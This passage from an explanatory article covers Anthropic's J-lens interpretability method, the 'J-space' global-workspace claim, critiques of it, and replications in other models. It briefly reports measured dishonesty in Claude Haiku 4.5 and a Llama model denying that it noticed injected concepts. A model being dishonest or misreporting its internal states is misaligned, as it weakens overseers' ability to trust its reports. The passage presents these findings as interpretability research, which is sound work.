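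They then took directions for whole concepts, made the same way as the "bread" direction in Lindsey's concept injection. They split each into a part that a few J-lens directions could account for and a remainder. The first part contained only 6–7% of the direction's variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder, adjusted to the same strength, worked 5% of the time.

Anthropic uses the term "J-space" for the set of activations that a few J-lens directions can express, and argues that it works like the "global workspace" in a theory of the human mind. In this theory, people can report information and reason deliberately with it when the brain makes it available to many of its specialized parts at once.

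### Whether the lens can find a concept without a word

The J-lens can't directly identify a concept that has no word, because it has one direction per token. Even "prompt injection", a familiar type of attack on AI systems, appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", which a person has to connect. The researchers can derive directions for longer phrases, but someone still has to supply the phrase.

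An unfamiliar concept could therefore show up as several loosely related words, or as nothing recognizable. The researchers couldn't make sense of the top tokens at some positions. They don't know whether this was noise, a concept without a single-token name, or something they failed to recognize. These positions would be a reasonable place to look for new concepts, but the lens alone can't show which explanation is correct.

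The 5% result isn't evidence against wordless concepts either, because the test measures whether a swap changes the word a model gives, and a concept without a word would fail it by definition. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of the model's activity lies outside it.

Some of that activity groups cases in a useful way. When Claude had to predict the next word of a passage, it correctly gave the adjective "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" was not among the lens's top tokens. When Claude was asked instead what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared among them at three positions in the same passage. Claude could use the category without preparing to name it. This category has a name, so it isn't a new concept, but a category without one could work the same way.

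People can also overinterpret the readouts in the same way as "shimmer". The researchers told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The word "damn" reached the top five tokens in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model. The researchers tentatively read this as a reaction to failing to suppress the thought, but acknowledge that the instruction itself may have caused it. The list shows which word became more likely, and people add the feeling they usually associate with that word.

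### Reactions to the workspace paper

Much of the reaction was about consciousness, but some of it also affects the search for concepts. Neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that using the J-space to track consciousness makes the claim unfalsifiable. The newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarizes the complaint that Anthropic dropped most of the requirements for a global workspace, keeping those that naturally come with being reportable. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop global workspace theory, instead find close similarities to the human workspace.

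Hoel's complaint is partly right. Researchers who look for directions that make a model say words will find directions tied to words, so the method can't show that a model thinks only in words. But the directions do more than determine which word a model reports. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when its work was interrupted, and this also made it more honest when it wasn't interrupted. On one test, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but made no difference to the model without this training.

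Hoel also points out that an older method, the logit lens, already captures much of the same structure. It skips $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly to an earlier layer's activations. Anthropic's researchers agree that it is useful but find it less reliable, especially in earlier layers. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core findings also hold in Qwen 3.6 27B and that both methods work, though the J-lens works better.

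The review also reports a finding that is closer to a new concept. When Qwen read ambiguous sentences, tokens such as the Chinese characters for "what does this mean" became active and seemed to affect how it processed the sentences. The model may be using a familiar phrase as an internal marker for ambiguity, which would give the phrase a use it doesn't have in ordinary Chinese. But the evidence is preliminary, and the use may not be new, since a person puzzled by a sentence might well think the same words.

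In another informal experiment, Pranav Viswanath repeated Lindsey's injection test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, separately injecting the part of each concept direction inside the J-space and the part outside it, which the lens leaves out. The model denied noticing anything when the injected part came from outside the J-space, but the injection still had causal effects. If this result holds up, asking models about their own states will systematically miss whatever they represent outside the J-space, including any concepts for which they have no word.
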